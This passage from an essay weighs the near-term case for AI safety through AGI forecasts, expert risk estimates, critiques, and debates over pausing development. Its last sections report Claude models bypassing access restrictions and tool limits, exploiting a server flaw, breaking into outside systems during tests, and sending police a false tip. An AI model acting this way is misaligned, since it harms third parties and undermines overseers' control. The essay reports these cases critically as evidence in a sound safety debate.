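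The final versions of the model distinguish the time before AGI exists from a pause just before its release. Researchers can learn far more once they have the actual system to study and test, so Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower gains after that. In many scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. A company with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead for extra safety work. Bostrom finds such a pause attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last too long, or push the work into secret or military programmes.

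Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objected in *full speed ahead* that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65, so he isn't only speaking for future generations. A reply in the discussion of the paper defends its approach on the grounds that concern for existing people is one part of a more complex ethics and is worth studying separately. Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his own 2003 paper found that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future people count.

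In 2022, MacAskill predicted that some people who learned about AI's importance without becoming longtermists would want to speed it up. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* supports speeding it up for a different reason, arguing that only short-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy, since experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. This is a good objection to detailed plans for the distant future, but a much weaker one to preventing extinction, because we can easily predict that one long-term effect of extinction is that there will be no more people.

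### Krakovna on pausing

Krakovna's view of a pause doesn't depend on these calculations. In a later comment, Krakovna supported regulation that would help developers coordinate and wrote that racing to AGI is bad. But Krakovna was unsure about calling for a pause now and thought it "quite plausibly better to pause later".

The reasons are practical. Any pause will probably be short, and researchers could make better use of it once they have stronger evidence of misalignment and AI systems that can do alignment research themselves. Calling for a pause too early could also look like a false alarm and use up political will needed later. In March 2023, the same month as the near-term post, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Krakovna signed it but in hindsight found it "a bit premature". A promise to pause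 under certain conditions seemed much easier to get adopted.

This is close to Bostrom's advice to save the pause for a late stage, but a longtermist could accept all of Krakovna's reasons. They are about when a pause would reduce the risk most, and none depends on weighing that risk against the lives of people who would die while waiting.

### How good the future is

Longtermists have another reason to depart from the near-term case, because they care about how good the future is as well as whether there is one. Alexander gave the example of work to gradually improve a civilisation's values, but thought longtermists rarely did it. MacAskill gave such work much more weight. In his reply to Alexander, he worried that people might solve alignment and then use AI to lock in bad values permanently, and he thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way. He developed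 the theme in a 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*.

A simple calculation shows why this appeals to longtermists. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, its future will on average be half as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45% of the best possible future. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 50%. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 90%. The second gain is nine times as large, though it might be much harder to achieve.

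The near-term case gives little reason to stop a small group from using obedient AI to take permanent control of the world if the group keeps everyone now alive healthy, rich and content. Those people might have few complaints, especially if the alternative was dying of old age. But the group's values could shape the lives of everyone born over the next million years. To prevent that, a longtermist might fund limits on who can control AI or efforts to keep later generations free to change course, even after researchers had solved alignment.

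## Whether the danger is near and likely enough

The near-term case depends on AGI arriving while most people alive today are still living, and on a real chance that it then kills them or takes control from them. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are easier to check than estimates of the danger. Forecasters have moved their dates much earlier since 2022, and AI has still progressed faster than most of them expected. Estimates of the danger range from less than one in a million to 99%.

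### When AGI might arrive

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The same question in 2022 had produced a 50% date of 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in one year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022.

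ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but researchers from the four new ones gave similar answers, so the wider pool doesn't explain the shift.

The wording of the question makes a big difference, however. The 50% date was 17 years away for the half of participants who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away for the half who were given years and asked for probabilities. The survey also asked some participants about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date for machines that could do every job was 2116. A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job too, but Grace and colleagues could not explain why the task and job dates are almost 70 years apart.

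This gap matters more to the near-term case than to longtermism. More than three-quarters of the people alive today should still be alive in 2047. By 2116, only some of today's small children will still be living.

People who work on AI safety now expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees and published answers from 59 of them, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and 73% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035.

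| Survey | Participants | What machines would be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 |

The last row uses an easier definition and a much more worried group, so the table exaggerates how far opinion has moved. But if the safety leaders are right, about 95% of today's population will live to see AGI.

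Recent events favour the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. He reports that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

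Some forecasts were far too slow. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecasts were also too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

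The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Their predictions were still worth heeding, even though they have an obvious interest in promising fast progress.

The most aggressive forecasts were still too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of its pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the transition to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power to delay it. They are also far less certain about the timing than the scenario's title suggests. In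 January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would come after 2195.

Todd's results make the near-term case's premise about when AGI will arrive much stronger than it was when Krakovna wrote. They don't show that AGI will be dangerous, because a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about whether people will keep control of it. But faster progress leaves less time for alignment research.

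### How likely a catastrophe is

Many AI researchers think AI will probably go well but might be a disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance.

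The safety leaders were more worried. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34.1%, and the median was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. These numbers are weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely go to a summit about existential risk. One critic added that the organisers had invited mostly people from one part of the safety community and recommended reading that pushed particular views. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before doing the reading.

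The figures also don't estimate the chance that AI kills people alive today. The question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and catastrophes as late as 2099, when few of today's adults will be alive. People can also lose control of their future permanently without dying. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, who argued for a ten-year delay, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die and humanity would have a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. If the survey's whole 25% median were a risk of AI takeover in the near future, his guesses would imply a 12.5% chance of death for the average person and about a 6% chance of extinction. The figures implied by the survey must be lower, because some of its 25% comes from other causes and later decades. They could be much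 lower and still exceed the 1% that Neel Nanda's argument for the near-term case required.

Nanda, now at DeepMind, hasn't become much more optimistic since 2022. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him as calling a chance of at least 10% "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The worry has spread well beyond safety researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

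But some careful people think the danger is negligible. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among those who gave an answer above zero, the 95th percentile was 37% and the 5th percentile was just under one in a million. With 8.2 billion people at stake, a 37% chance means about three billion expected deaths, while one in a million means about 8,000, fewer than malaria causes in a week. At the lower estimate, the near-term case fails. Superforecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, so their confidence that it is safe deserves somewhat less weight, but that doesn't justify adopting the highest estimates instead.

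### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed case against a near and likely catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people to change how they work. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while the later stages stay slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Change is even slower where mistakes can kill people. A widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested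 it, and failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next program.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects people from misaligned AI. A company would normally try a system on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones, and a system that took instructions too literally, as in the Midas story, would fail those early trials. They also think people can control a system cleverer than themselves by limiting what it has access to, monitoring it, auditing its work and keeping a way to shut it down.

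They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but AI catastrophes have no past record or tested theory from which to calculate the risk. The critics therefore want governments to prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm over drastic measures that make sense only if one particular estimate is right. The lack of a reliable estimate is a bigger problem for the near-term case than for longtermism, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because an estimate of one in a million is no easier to justify than one of 10%.

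So far, their account of slow adoption looks right. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or GDP, as most forecasters expected. The safety argument has fared worse, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories can't protect anyone from a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. One was a research model that Anthropic never intended to release.

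### Why experts disagree

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why such people disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, drawn from interviews with AI researchers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are six of the nine, with the average rating from each group:

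| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
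| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The experts' answers fell into two clusters: some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Experts who thought future AIs would lack goals were also more likely to think that people could turn them off and that the risks were overstated.

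Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of participants knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew less about it were more likely to call the risks overstated. Similarly, 41% of participants who knew little about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

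This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. When Field gave each participant one of four short articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, their views barely changed. Only about ten participants were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship programme.

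The most important number for the near-term case may be the 27% of experts who thought existing methods could produce AGI. If the other experts are right, AGI requires a new idea, and nobody knows how long that will take. One participant complained that people who predict AGI "extrapolate naively" from graphs. A trend can always level off, but the experts answered before the progress that Todd measured, and over those 18 months people who extrapolated the fastest recent trends made better predictions than people who expected a slowdown.

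### Harms that are already happening

Other critics accept counting only people alive today, but ask why a catastrophe that may never happen should get the attention when AI is already hurting some of those people. AlgorithmWatch objects to treating AGI as more urgent than democratic governance or corporate accountability. In one case of existing harm, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Such harm doesn't have to be forecast, and there are well-understood ways to prevent it, such as independent audits and a proper right of appeal.

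Defenders of the near-term case have to point to how many living people would be harmed. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 82 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to today's AI. So a critic who accepts the 1% has to argue that money spent on alignment won't reduce that risk, or that governments owe more to people their own systems have wronged.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that the two kinds of work overlap, so people don't have to choose between them as often as this dispute implies. Independent testing before release can reveal both racial bias and an ability to hack computers. Rules that require companies to report accidents, let outsiders inspect their systems, and pay for the damage they cause would also help with both. But research on whether a future AI might hide its goals doesn't help a parent falsely accused of fraud,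 and a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to give to each.

Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then measured how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

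With a sample this large, the experiments are good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make readers worry less about the other. But having people read headlines can't show what happens when a parliament has time for only one AI bill, or when a foundation divides its budget. AlgorithmWatch's complaint was partly about where funders put their money, which the experiments didn't test.

### What present misbehaviour shows

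AI systems have started to do some harm by acting in ways their developers didn't intend, which makes it harder to separate present problems from alignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which its AI model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

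Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers another case, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a message claiming to remember someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam.

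The false tip looks like a careless attempt to complete a badly specified task, with no sign of intent to mislead a murder investigation. The cases where Claude got around restrictions are more worrying, because when a restriction blocked the task, the model bypassed it instead of stopping. Alignment researchers have long predicted this kind of behaviour, though the stakes in these cases were low.

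Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as bad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

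So the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the conditions, and a rate from one set of tests is weak evidence about ordinary use. The model's motives are also hard to work out. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers couldn't yet tell when the model understood that its actions were real. Breaking into a company because it seems imaginary is a dangerous mistake, but it is much more alarming if the model knows the company is real.

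For AI to kill or permanently overpower humanity, it would have to keep pursuing an aim that people were trying to stop, and be capable enough to succeed. Nothing in the October report tests whether Claude would do that, so the report shouldn't move anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 50%. It does bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in its internal evaluations, which is the sort of ordinary control they have in mind. But their argument also depends on people noticing failures while the stakes are low, and the Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the false tip.
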